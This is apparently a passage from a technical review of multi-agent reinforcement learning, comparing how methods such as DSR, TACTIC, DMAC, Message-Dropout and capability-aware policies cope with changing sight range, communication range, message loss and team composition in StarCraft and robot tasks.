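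This may explain why other groups found no consistent decline. In the 2023 workshop paper by Yu and colleagues, QMIX's win rate in Air-Ground Recon rose at every step as the sight range went from 5 to 30. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX at ranges of 5, 9 and 15 on three SMAC maps and found no common trend. On the marine map, it won about 95% of battles at every range. As the range increased, its win rate went from 84% to 70% to 66% on 3S-vs-5Z, and from 31% to 6% to 22% on a harder map. These figures are averages of only three training runs, and chance had a large effect on them. The mean and standard deviation behind the 31% imply that one run won 93% of its battles and the other two won none.

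The dilemma partly remains even when the mixing network has the true state. Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX this way on SMACv2 in *Task-Agnostic Contrastive pre-Training for Inter-Agent Communication*, multiplying every unit's normal sight range by 0.2, 1 or 5. With teams of five, the average win rate was 0.63 at the normal range and 0.61 at five times that range. With teams of 20, it dropped from 0.59 to 0.44. Distraction would produce this pattern, since each additional unit in view adds inputs. SMAC's default rescaling of distances could also contribute.

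### Searching for one good range

Liao and colleagues respond to the dilemma by letting the training process choose the range. Their method, Dynamic Sight Range Selection (DSR), treats the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Before each episode $e$, a controller picks one range for the whole team from a list $D$:

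$$d_e=\arg\max_{d\in D}\left[\bar r_e(d)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \min(e,w)}{N_e(d)}}\,\right].$$

Here $\bar r_e(d)$ is the average return at range $d$ over the last $w$ episodes, and $N_e(d)$ is the number of those episodes that used $d$. The first term favours ranges that have done well, and the second adds a bonus for ranges the controller has seldom tried lately. Their sum is called an upper confidence bound because it is an optimistic estimate of how good the range might be. The average excludes older episodes because the policy keeps changing, and a range that was too confusing early on may be useful later.

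Liao and colleagues set $c=2$ and $w=5{,}000$ and scaled the returns to lie roughly between 0 and 1. If three ranges have average returns of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula implies that the controller ends up using them for about 4,450, 410 and 140 of every 5,000 episodes, so it mostly uses the best range but still tries the others. After training, the team uses only the range with the highest recent average.

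They compared DSR with ordinary QMIX at a fixed range, with five training runs for each setting:

- **Level-Based Foraging.** In the hardest version, the share of food collected rose from 0.34 to 0.80 when the fixed-range team could see the whole grid, and from 0.28 to 0.77 when it could see six cells in each direction. In the version that demands the least cooperation, both methods came close to the maximum.
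- **Multi-Robot Warehouse.** Two robots fetch shelves and earn a point per delivery. On the smaller map, the score rose from 5.8 to 11.9 against a fixed range of 3, though with a standard deviation of 6.5 between runs. DSR settled on a range of 1, the shortest available. On the larger map both methods delivered almost nothing.
- **SMAC.** DSR averaged between 0.54 and 0.57 over the six maps, whether the longest range on its list was 9, 15 or 21.

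With DSR, the average result rose in 20 of the 28 settings, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. In SMAC, most of the benefit came from avoiding long ranges. DSR more than doubled the win rate compared with a fixed range of 21, but added only about 0.04 compared with the standard range of 9. The SMAC gains also depend on the joined-up observations, which make long sight unusually harmful.

DSR also beat the attention mechanism of Shao and colleagues in three StarCraft settings with changing teams. For that comparison, Liao and colleagues switched off the rival method's central coach, which normally sends messages.

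During its early episodes, DSR looks a lot like domain randomisation, because the range changes from one episode to the next and a single policy learns from all of them. But the two methods have different aims:

$$\text{DSR:}\;\max_{d\in D}\,\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,d)\qquad\qquad\text{randomisation:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,d)\big].$$

DSR searches for the sight range at which a team can do best, and Liao and colleagues suggest that engineers could use it to choose a sensor. But a team in fog cannot choose how far it sees, so it needs a policy that works at whatever range it gets.

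DSR provides some evidence about the order in which to train on different ranges. In the foraging game it usually began with short ranges and moved to longer ones, and on one SMAC map it moved from 6 to 12 and beat every fixed range. Liao and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule in the foraging game, going from 2 to 10 in five equal phases. It did better than training at 10 throughout, but performance dropped noticeably at each switch, so skill at one range did not carry over fully even to the next. Giving the controller ten ranges to choose from instead of five slowed learning, which suggests that sampling many ranges can make training slower.

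### Random ranges in the message system

Yu, Mishra and colleagues designed TACTIC to produce policies that still work when sight range changes after training. It first trains a message system on recorded battles, then trains a policy that uses that system. The recordings don't have to include rewards or skilled play. In a test on one map, 6,000 episodes of random actions worked almost as well as episodes from the early stages of QMIX training.

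The first stage trains three networks:

1. A state encoder turns the full state of the battle, described from agent $i$'s position, into a vector $\hat z_i$.
2. A message generator receives only what the agent would see within a range $r$ and produces messages for its teammates.
3. An integrator merges that same limited view with the incoming messages into a vector $z_i$.

The goal is for $z_i$ to match $\hat z_i$, so that an agent with a limited view and some messages ends up with nearly the same description as one that sees everything. TACTIC does this with a contrastive loss, which pulls related vectors together and pushes unrelated ones apart:

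$$L=\sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\upsilon)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\upsilon)}.$$

$P(i)$ contains the vectors from nearby moments of the same episode, which should resemble $z_i$. $A(i)$ contains all the other vectors in the batch, including those from other episodes or from much earlier or later. The constant $\upsilon$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. One loss of this form aligns the state vectors of different agents, and a second aligns each agent's $z_i$ with its $\hat z_i$. Two other objectives require the vectors to contain enough information to reconstruct the state and predict what happens next.

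The algorithm draws a sight range $r$ at random and masks everything beyond it in the recorded state, so one recorded moment can supply examples at any range. In the second stage, the algorithm freezes the message generator and integrator, and QMIX trains a policy on their output at a single fixed range.

TACTIC is therefore only partly a case of domain randomisation. Yu and colleagues do not give the limits or the distribution of $r$, so readers cannot tell whether tests at 0.2 or 5 times the normal sight range fall within the values used to train the message system. Any range other than the one used to train the policy is new to it.

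The TACTIC experiments also did not include a version trained with $r$ held fixed. Some of TACTIC's advantage may come from having messages that describe the whole battle, regardless of the ranges used to train them.

### What happens when the range changes

Yu and colleagues trained policies at 0.2, 1 and 5 times the normal sight range and tested each at nine ratios from 0.2 to 5. They did this for each StarCraft race (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) and for teams of 5, 10 and 20, with five training runs each. The table averages the win rates over the nine combinations of race and team size.

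| Method | Ratio in training | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 1 | Tested at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | 1 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| | 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| TACTIC | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| | 5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Plain QMIX is almost useless at sight ranges far from the one it trained on, but small changes do little harm. For a QMIX team trained at the normal range, cutting the sight range by a fifth lowers the win rate by 0.04, and cutting it by two fifths lowers the win rate by 0.23. Doubling the range does more harm, lowering the win rate by 0.38.

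TACTIC holds up far better. Terran teams of five trained at a sight range of 0.2 and tested at 5 won 0.41 of battles with it, while the five baselines in the published comparison scored between 0.05 and 0.11. Yu and colleagues say all five scored under 0.10, but they report 0.10 for NDQ and 0.11 for MASIA.

When the training and test ranges match, TACTIC beats QMIX at short range and is slightly behind at the other two. The largest deficit is for Terran teams of 20 at five times the normal range, where TACTIC's win rate was 0.28 and QMIX's was 0.54. A policy can also play badly even if changes in sight range barely affect it. When Yu and colleagues removed both of the extra training objectives, the win rate of Terran teams of five stayed between 0.17 and 0.22 for every combination of training and test range.

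The table also shows how much a policy loses by training at the wrong range, which Sur and colleagues' tests could not show. At a ratio of 0.2, QMIX wins 0.09 of battles if it trained at the normal range and 0.39 if it trained at 0.2, a loss of 0.30. For TACTIC the figures are 0.31 and 0.50, a loss of 0.19, even though its message system had trained on random ranges. Randomising the range when training the policy itself might recover some of this loss.

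Part of that loss may be due to rescaled distances. SMAC divides distances by the sight range, and Yu and colleagues do not mention changing this. If they kept it, an enemy at the same distance would give a reading 25 times smaller at a ratio of 5 than at 0.2, which alone could ruin a policy.

Policies can also be written as ordinary computer programs, whose rules people can read. Zhang and colleagues had an AI coding agent read SMAC's source code and write such programs for the standard sight range of 9. At a range of 15, the programs still won between 98% and 100% of battles on the three maps. At a range of 5, they won 93% in 3S-vs-5Z but only 4% on the marine map and 6% on the remaining map. QMIX trained at a range of 5 won 95% of battles on the marine map, so the information needed to win there was still available.

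One of the programs shows how rescaling might do this. It multiplies each distance reading by 9 to undo SMAC's division, and tells a ranged unit to retreat when an enemy Zealot, a melee fighter, comes within 2.8. If SMAC divided by 5 instead, the program would overestimate every distance by a factor of 1.8, and the unit would retreat only when the Zealot was about 1.6 away. At a range of 15, the program would underestimate distances, and the unit would retreat early, at about 4.7. The coding agent then revised the programs for the shorter range without playing any more battles. The win rate on this program's map rose from 6% to 34%, so a better program was possible, but the win rate on the marine map did not improve.

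### Longer sight has a simple remedy

Neural policies can avoid most of the harm from longer sight without retraining. An agent that sees further than it did in training can discard every unit beyond its old range and keep the old scale for distances. Its observations are then the same as in training, and so is its expected win rate, because sight range in SMAC affects only what agents observe. Going by the table, QMIX trained at the normal range would win 0.62 of battles at five times that range, compared with 0.05 when it uses the full view and 0.37 for TACTIC. Yu and colleagues do not include this baseline.

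Discarding the extra inputs loses any benefit of seeing further, but that benefit was small in these experiments. QMIX trained at five times the normal range beat QMIX trained at the normal range in only one of the nine combinations, by 0.74 to 0.71. Randomisation can therefore help most when sight range shrinks, because agents cannot recover the information they no longer see.

### No direct test yet

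Searches on this topic found no study that draws a new sight range for each episode or agent throughout training and then tests the policy at unseen ranges. TACTIC and DSR come closest. DSR gives all agents the same range, and Liao and colleagues leave separate ranges for future work. SMACv2's random unit types differ in sight range, so every policy in the table was trained with a little variation, but this was not enough to protect QMIX from large changes.

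It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.30 loss for QMIX, or the 0.19 loss for TACTIC, a randomised policy would recover. The TigerClaw experiment outlined earlier could answer the equivalent question for that scenario if the test at 40 pixels also included the specialist trained at 30, with everything beyond 30 pixels masked. If the generalist cannot beat the masked specialist, randomisation has added nothing at long range.

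## Communication range: training for broken and changing networks

Sight range affects agents one at a time, but communication range affects them in pairs. Two agents can exchange messages only when they are close enough, so the range and the agents' positions together determine a network. Agarwal, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *LPAC*, state the usual rule for robots at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$ with communication range $r$:

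$$(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}(t)\iff \lVert p_i(t)-p_j(t)\rVert\le r,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(t)$ is the set of working links at time $t$. Drawing a new $r$ for each episode therefore draws a new network.

### One interval, two tasks

Suppose 20 agents, each with a communication range of $r$ metres, stand at random points in a square 100 m on a side. Each of an agent's 19 teammates is within range with a probability of about $\pi r^2/10{,}000$, the area of the circle the agent can reach divided by the area of the square. An agent therefore has about $19\pi r^2/10{,}000$ neighbours on average. This estimate is slightly too high because part of the circle falls outside the square when an agent is near an edge.

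| Range | Neighbours, simple formula | Neighbours, allowing for edges | Agents with no neighbour, ignoring edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 20 m | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 30 m | 5.4 | 4.1 | under 0.1 |
| 50 m | 14.9 | 9.2 | practically none |

A network is connected when a chain of links joins every pair of agents. The standard estimate for $n$ random points in an area $A$ puts the onset of connection where the expected number of isolated agents falls to about one:

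$$n\,e^{-n\pi r^2/A}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\sqrt{\frac{A\ln n}{\pi n}}\approx 22\text{ m}.$$

With only 20 agents the change is gradual, and the edges push it towards longer ranges, so 22 m is a rough guide.

A range drawn uniformly from 10 to 50 m falls below 22 m in 30% of episodes. At 10 m, more than half the agents can't reach anyone, so to do well they have to act alone or look for teammates. At 50 m, an agent hears directly from about half the team and has to pick out the messages that matter. Training over the whole interval mixes these two tasks, and an average score could hide a failure at one of them. A fair test would report results for fragmented and connected networks separately.

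### Range limits, loss, delay and jamming

Communication can fail in several ways, and a policy that copes with one may not cope with another:

- A range limit silences distant teammates for as long as they stay distant. Agents can restore contact by moving.
- Random loss removes messages regardless of distance, but the next message may get through.
- Delay delivers every message late, so it describes a situation that may have changed. One project with small cars, described later, randomises this.
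- Jamming can block a whole area at once, and a hostile jammer may pick the links that matter most.
- Limited bandwidth restricts how much an agent can send.

The agents with a 30 m range have 5.4 neighbours by the simple formula. Losing half of all messages at random leaves each agent with 2.7 messages per step, and so does cutting the range to 21 m. But if the agents hardly move for five steps, random loss has only a 1 in 32 chance of blocking every message from a given neighbour, so an agent with a memory can still piece together almost everything, slightly out of date. With the shorter range, the same distant neighbours stay out of reach for all five steps. Training with random loss is therefore a poor substitute for training with a varied range.

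Range also interacts with bandwidth. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, define a common budget $\beta$ by

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that an agent transmits to, $k$ is the number of communication rounds per step, and $d$ is how many numbers each message contains. With $\beta=8$ and one round per step, the agents in the square could send 39 numbers at a range of 30 m but only 17 at 50 m, if they transmit to everyone within reach. Canesse and colleagues also designed a network that keeps messages separate from the vector the policy uses to choose actions, so smaller messages do not shrink the policy's own input. They report only marginal losses as the budget falls.

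### Policies that accept any number of neighbours

An ordinary neural network needs a fixed-length input, but the number of neighbours varies. The shared-picture agents in the StarCraft command exercise had an input slot for each possible teammate and filled the empty ones with zeros. *Learning of Coordination Policies for Robotic Swarms* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2017) divided the area around each robot into nine zones and averaged the messages from each zone.

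Graph neural networks avoid fixed slots. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, give a general form for one layer. Leaving out optional information about the links, it is

$$h_i^{(l)}=\psi\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \bigoplus_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\phi\big(h_i^{(l-1)},h_j^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that describes agent $i$'s situation, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is its current set of neighbours. The function $\phi$ processes each neighbour's vector in the same way, $\bigoplus$ merges the results by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and $\psi$ updates the agent's own vector. Merging works for any number of neighbours in any order, so the same trained weights can run with two neighbours or 15.

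Graph attention replaces the plain sum or mean with a weighted one. A learned function gives each neighbour a score $e_{ij}$, and the weights are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{j'\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\exp(e_{ij'})}.$$

If the agents exchange their updated vectors after every layer, information travels one link further each time. After three rounds, an agent can learn about a teammate three links away, well beyond its own range.

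None of this guarantees good decisions on a new network. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so a policy trained with two may receive far larger values with 15. A mean avoids that but loses the number of neighbours. Attention weights add up to one, so an important message gets less weight when there are more neighbours. If one message scores 2 points above each of the others, it gets 79% of the weight among three neighbours and 35% among 15. Information also cannot cross a gap in the network, however many rounds of messages the agents exchange.

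Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that agents can end up with conflicting descriptions of the same teammate if they communicate only once per step and then compute several layers on their own. They add that existing methods do not yet fully deal with noisy or lost messages. At least four of the twelve methods they survey also need a central hub that every agent can reach during execution, which rules out a limited communication range.

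LPAC uses a graph network to control robots that spread out to monitor an area, and it learned by imitating a planner with full knowledge of the area. Agarwal and colleagues report that the policies transferred to larger areas with more robots without losing performance. But if the density of robots stays the same, so does the typical number of neighbours, which makes this an easier test than a change of range. LPAC also divides neighbours' relative positions by the communication range, so a new range rescales these inputs as well as changing which robots can communicate. A new sight range rescales inputs in SMAC in the same way.

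### Learning with a shorter range

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) trained StarCraft teams that use graph attention during both training and play. Each agent adjusts its own attention network without a central learner, then averages the weights with those of its neighbours. An extra training term rewards neighbours for forming similar descriptions of the battle.

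At the standard range of 9, these teams matched or beat the centrally trained baselines on nine of ten maps. Shaik and colleagues then cut the range to 4 on two of the hardest maps. In one, six Hydralisks fight eight Zealots, and the other, MMM2, has a mixed team of ten. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Map | Range 9 | Range 4, one round of messages | Range 4, one round per agent in the team |
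|---|---|---|---|
| Six Hydralisks against eight Zealots | 95.0 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| MMM2 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 93.1 |

The teams in the last two columns are specialists trained at range 4. They trained for 40 million steps, compared with 20 million and 30 million at range 9, but with the most rounds they still won 11 and 6 percentage points fewer battles than the teams at range 9. These gaps probably reflect missing information, which randomised training could not restore. The extra rounds helped by less than the standard deviation of the results.

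The experiment does not show how a team trained at range 9 would do at range 4, so we cannot use it to estimate how much performance a generalist might recover. It is also unclear whether the agents lost only contact with teammates or sight of units too, because the text describes a shorter communication range while the tables call the same quantity sight range. The experiment does not test fragmented networks either, since the method assumes a connected network and each agent at range 4 still had links to about half the team on average.

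### Spreading traffic over more links

A team can have many working communication links and still depend on a few of them. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this with T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to talk to. In StarCraft, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the messages.

Their remedy, DMAC, applies a form of worst-case training to the network. It trains an adversary that chooses which links to block at each step. The adversary gets a higher reward when the team does badly and when fewer links are blocked, so it learns to find the links that matter most. DMAC then retrains T2MAC with the adversary active, so the agents have to find other ways to communicate.

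On a StarCraft map with nine agents, the retrained team used its links more evenly. The standard deviation of traffic between links fell from 14.0 to 9.0, with almost no change in the average. Ma and colleagues tested the teams with false messages:

| Condition | T2MAC | T2MAC retrained with DMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| False messages from a trained attacker | 27.8% | 60.4% |
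| Random messages | 32.1% | 69.9% |

The better of two alternative defences reached only 37.6% against the trained attacker. DMAC also performed best on the other three tasks and when Ma and colleagues applied it to a second communication method, I2C.

The gains are large, and they held when the test used false messages instead of the missing ones used in training. However, the main results do not include a team retrained with randomly blocked links, so they do not show whether the adversary was necessary. A range limit could also reduce the benefit, since spreading traffic across other teammates helps only if they are within range.

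### Dropping messages at random

In *Message-Dropout*, the oldest and simplest of these methods, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) randomly replaced whole messages with zeros during training but always kept the agent's own observation. Their first aim was to speed up learning, because each additional teammate adds to the input. In a grid game where agents chase and surround targets, dropout made learning easier, and of the rates they tried, about 0.2 to 0.3 gave the best results, even though every message arrived in the test. With eight agents, a team trained without dropout did worse than one that never communicated.

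Kim and colleagues then broke links after training. With half the links broken, the dropout team still beat both the team trained with all messages and the team trained without messages. With every link broken, the team trained without messages did best.

The training distribution probably explains that last result. At a dropout rate of 0.2, an agent with seven teammates loses all seven messages about once in 78,000 training samples. The agents therefore had almost as little training on total message loss as on settings outside the training range.

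Drawing the dropout rate itself at random solves this. Suppose each message arrives with probability $p$, and $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that exactly $k$ of $m$ messages arrive is

$$\int_0^1\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}\,dp=\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With seven teammates, every count from zero to seven is equally likely, so the agent receives nothing in one sample out of eight.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) trained teams this way in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the domain randomisation objective, where the scenario parameter is the probability that each agent receives each teammate's observation. In their main experiments, this probability, $p$, is the same for every pair of agents.

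Most of their tasks are hard to do unless the agents share observations. In HearSee, one agent knows where a landmark is but not its own position, while the other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's. In the SpreadXY tasks, some agents observe only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones. The table shows average returns with QMIX when $p$ is also random during testing. Higher returns are better.

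| Task | Trained without messages | Trained with every message | Trained with random loss | Missing messages predicted (MARO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerListener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.1 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −28.8 |
| SpreadXY, two agents | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 | −145.7 |
| SpreadXY, four agents | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,024.6 | −850.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −401.4 | −382.3 |
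| Level-Based Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

When communication was unreliable, teams trained with perfect communication did worse on average than teams with no messages at all in five of the six tasks, though in some cases only slightly. Training with random message loss gave better results than training with perfect communication in all six tasks. Telling the agents which messages were missing made almost no further difference, perhaps because they could already recognise a missing message from its row of zeros.

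The last column shows results for MARO, which is Santos and colleagues' own method. A recurrent network learns to predict how all the agents' observations will change, and each agent uses its own copy of the network to fill in any observations that fail to arrive. MARO clearly beat random loss alone on both SpreadXY tasks and on SpreadBlindfold, but did worse in the foraging game.

The benefit of random loss also depended on the learning algorithm. With IPPO, in which the agents learn independently, random loss in training lowered the return from −39.5 to −45.2 in SpeakerListener and from −81.8 to −102.9 in HearSee, compared with training on every message. Each result comes from only three training runs. All these tests are in-range because $p$ has the same distribution in training and testing, and the averages do not isolate how much training with random loss lowers a team's return when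 every message arrives.

Searches turned up no experiment that randomises communication range in each training episode and then tests at unseen ranges. TACTIC's learned messages come close in one respect, but its training varies the sender's sight range rather than its communication range. Software that drops messages at random would need little change to run such an experiment, because a distance check could decide which messages to drop instead.

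### Do groups that communicate adapt better?

The experiments described so far disrupt communication. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025) left communication intact and changed the rest of the environment to test whether groups that communicate keep more of their performance than groups that don't.

Their measure compares a group's return in its original environment $M$, written $U(M)$, with its return in changed environments $M'$. A group is $C_K$-resilient in expectation if

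$$\mathbb{E}_{M'\sim\Psi\,\mid\,\delta(M,M')\le K}\big[U(M')\big]\ \ge\ C_K\,U(M),$$

where $\Psi$ is a distribution over environments, $\delta$ measures how much has changed, and $K$ is the largest change allowed. A $C_K$ of 0.6 means that the group keeps at least 60% of its original return on average.

The three games were Cleanup, Harvest and Multi-Taxi. In Cleanup, seven agents harvest apples for themselves but have to clean a river so that the apples grow back. Harvest has no river, but apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one place. In Multi-Taxi, two or three taxis carry passengers around a grid. The changes added walls, moved the river or the starting positions, or removed apples and passengers.

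Shraga and colleagues compared groups of agents without communication to groups using one of four protocols. In the first, agents send messages that influence what their teammates do next. In the second, they broadcast their most surprising experiences, which are added directly to their teammates' training data. In the other two, agents learn to choose simple signals that reduce either their own surprise or the whole group's. The table gives the average share of the original return over eight runs.

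| Protocol | Cleanup, K = 50 | Cleanup, K = 200 | Harvest, K = 200 | Multi-Taxi, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Influencing teammates | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Sharing experiences | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Signals to reduce own surprise | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Signals to reduce group surprise | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Groups that communicated kept a larger share in 35 of the 36 comparisons and tied in the other. These comparisons also cover a middle level of change. The difference was greatest after large changes in Cleanup. The pattern is consistent, although many of the individual differences are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, and the 35 results are not independent because all the comparisons for a given game and level of change use the same baseline.

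Shraga and colleagues note that agents who do nothing could appear highly resilient on a ratio like this, because they have no performance to lose. Weak initial performance did not inflate the communicating groups' scores here, since they nearly always earned more than the silent groups before the change as well. In Cleanup, the groups that used signals to reduce group surprise earned 11.4 before the change, compared with 3.6 for the silent groups. After the largest changes, the signalling groups still earned roughly 3.1, almost as much as the silent groups had earned in the original environment.

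The study's definition of resilience differs from both formulas introduced earlier. Conditions never return to normal after the change, and the agents keep training. The scores therefore reflect how well a group relearns, whereas domain randomisation is meant to produce a policy that needs no relearning. Sharing experiences, for example, gives every agent more data to learn from, which would not help a team whose policies were already fixed. The links also kept working throughout, and the dropout experiments suggest that a group used to reliable messages could lose its advantage if the disturbance cut those links.

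## Capabilities: teams of robots and units with varying abilities

Sight range and communication range limit what an agent knows. A capability is a measurable trait that determines what the agent can do, such as speed, payload, sensing radius, accuracy or health. Engineers can describe robot $i$ with a capability vector $c_i$, a list of numbers with a zero for anything the robot cannot do. If the list gives speed, payload and sensing radius, a fast carrier without sensors might be (0.5, 12, 0).

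A common alternative to capability vectors is to give each agent an identity number. When all agents share one policy, the number lets the network learn different behaviour for each agent, but it contains no information about the agent's abilities. The usual encoding is a row of zeros with a single one in the agent's position, so the codes of two nearly identical robots are as far apart as those of a fast robot and a slow one. A new robot has no number. With capability vectors, a new robot that carries 10 units falls between known robots that carry 8 and 12, and the network can treat it accordingly.

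### A bound on the cost of changing the team

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how much a team's best achievable return can change when its members change. They assume that each agent contributes to the reward in proportion to its capabilities:

$$R(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\big(c_i\cdot W s\big).$$

Here $Ws$ lists what each capability is worth in state $s$, and the entries of each $c_i$ add up to one. The influence weight $a_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's effect, and these shares also add up to one. Transition probabilities depend on capabilities in the same way. For teams $x$ and $y$, with best achievable returns $V^*_x$ and $V^*_y$, the bound is

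$$|V^*_x-V^*_y|\le\frac{s_{\max}+\gamma\,d\,V_{\text{mid}}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\Psi,$$

$$\Psi=\Big\lVert\sum_i a^x_i(c^x_i-c^y_i)\Big\rVert_\infty+\Big\lVert\sum_i(a^x_i-a^y_i)\,c^y_i\Big\rVert_\infty .$$

- $\Psi$ measures how different the teams are. The double bars pick out the largest entry of a list, ignoring its sign. The left-hand part is therefore the largest change in any one capability, averaged over the team, and the right-hand part is the effect of some agents gaining or losing influence.
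- $s_{\max}$ is the most that all the capabilities together can be worth in one state.
- $d$ is the number of capabilities, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the highest return that team $y$ can expect from any state. Their product limits the harm from changed transitions.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the differences over all future steps.

The proof first considers a single step, where replacing one team with the other changes the reward by at most $s_{\max}\Psi$ and shifts the probabilities of the next states by at most $d\Psi$ in total. Each unit of shifted probability reduces future return by at most $V_{\text{mid}}$. Adding up these effects over all later steps gives the fraction above, apart from the extra $1/\gamma$, which comes from the random starting state.

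If team $x$ reuses the best policy for team $y$, it loses at most twice the bound. A corollary extends this to a policy trained on many teams, assuming it has learned to play perfectly with each of them. If the policy is given a new team's capabilities and plays the best strategy for the most similar training team, it loses at most twice the fraction times the distance between those two teams. Extra training teams therefore help if they fill gaps in the training distribution, while near-duplicates of existing teams add little.

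In practice the bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, two capabilities, $s_{\max}=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100. If the best return is close to 100, the fraction is about 10,100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\Psi$ is below 0.01.

The assumption of proportional contributions is a bigger problem, because it makes only the team's average capabilities matter. A team of two robots with equal influence, one that can carry only lumber and one that can carry only concrete, has the same average as a team of two all-rounders, so $\Psi$ is zero and the model gives both teams the same best return. The model therefore leaves out the benefits of dividing the work. Mahajan and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on products of up to $k$ capabilities, which can represent these benefits. For such rewards, their limit on how much a small change in one agent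 can affect the reward grows like $k2^k$, from 2 at $k=1$ to 10,240 at $k=10$.

### Early tests with new line-ups and weakened units

In the same 2022 paper, Mahajan and colleagues tested QMIX and other standard algorithms in StarCraft battles with ten units a side. Both sides always had the same units, so a good team could win nearly every time. In the version with Terran units, they trained on 22 line-ups and tested on 8 others. In a harder version, the 17 training line-ups had only two unit types each, while most test line-ups had all three.

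The experiments also varied the accuracy or health of individual units, on maps from the original benchmark. The reductions added up to the loss of about one unit, so three marines might have accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Testing used combinations that were not used in training.

Every agent received its own capabilities as input, and the experiment compared policies that also received their teammates' capabilities with policies that did not. The extra information helped when units had reduced accuracy or health, though less on harder maps. It made little difference with new line-ups, particularly in the harder version, where win rates were low either way. The networks may have made poor use of unit types because they received them as codes with no numerical meaning.

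A predator–prey game gave a clearer result. Four hunters of varying strength could catch a prey animal only if their combined strength at least matched its health. Policies that were given the hunters' strengths did better than policies that weren't when familiar kinds of hunter appeared in new teams. But they did slightly worse when a team included a hunter of strength 4, because training had covered only strengths of 1 to 3. A hunter of strength 4 could catch any of the prey alone, which no hunter in training could do. Giving a network capability values outside the training range can therefore make it perform worse than having no capability input.

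### Capability vectors against identity numbers

Howell, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities*, compared the two kinds of input directly. They trained each policy on five teams of four robots and switched teams every ten episodes. There were two tasks:

- **Material transport.** Robots with different capacities for lumber and concrete fill a quota of each at a building site. The team loses reward for delivering too much.
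- **Sensor network.** Robots with different sensing radii spread out to cover as much area as possible while staying connected.

All robots on a team shared one policy, and each of five policy designs was trained three times. Two designs gave each robot an identity number as input, one with messages between robots and one without. Two others gave each robot its own capabilities as input, again with and without messages, and those messages contained only observations. In the fifth design, the messages also included the robots' capabilities.

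On the training teams, policies given each robot's identity number did about as well as policies given its capabilities, although the capability policies finished the transport task in fewer steps. Howell and colleagues then mixed the same robots into 100 new teams of three, four or five. Each robot kept its old identity number, so the network had enough information to tell what the robot could do, but the identity policies did worse than the capability policies in both tasks. They had probably learned how particular robots behave in particular teams, but not how that behaviour depends on the robots' capabilities.

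Whether the robots needed to share their capabilities depended on the task. In material transport, the best policy used no messages. Each robot could already see how much material had arrived, so it needed to know only its own capacity. In the sensor network, each robot has to space itself from its neighbours according to their sensing radii as well as its own, and the policies that shared capabilities did best. Policies that took capabilities as input but exchanged no messages did poorly there, even on the training teams.

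The ranking was the same for robots with capability values that had not occurred in training, though this is a milder test than using values outside the training range. This test excluded identity numbers because the new robots had none. In material transport, the advantage of capabilities over identity numbers also held for teams of 8, 10 and 15 robots.

Howell and colleagues then ran the sensor-network policies on the Robotarium, a public test bed with physical robots. Both capability-aware policies that used messages formed working networks with three and four robots. The policy without messages often steered robots towards each other, so the test bed's safety software had to intervene. Every robot could communicate with every other throughout these experiments, so they did not test what happens when a robot is too far away to announce its capabilities.

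### Networks that change with the robot

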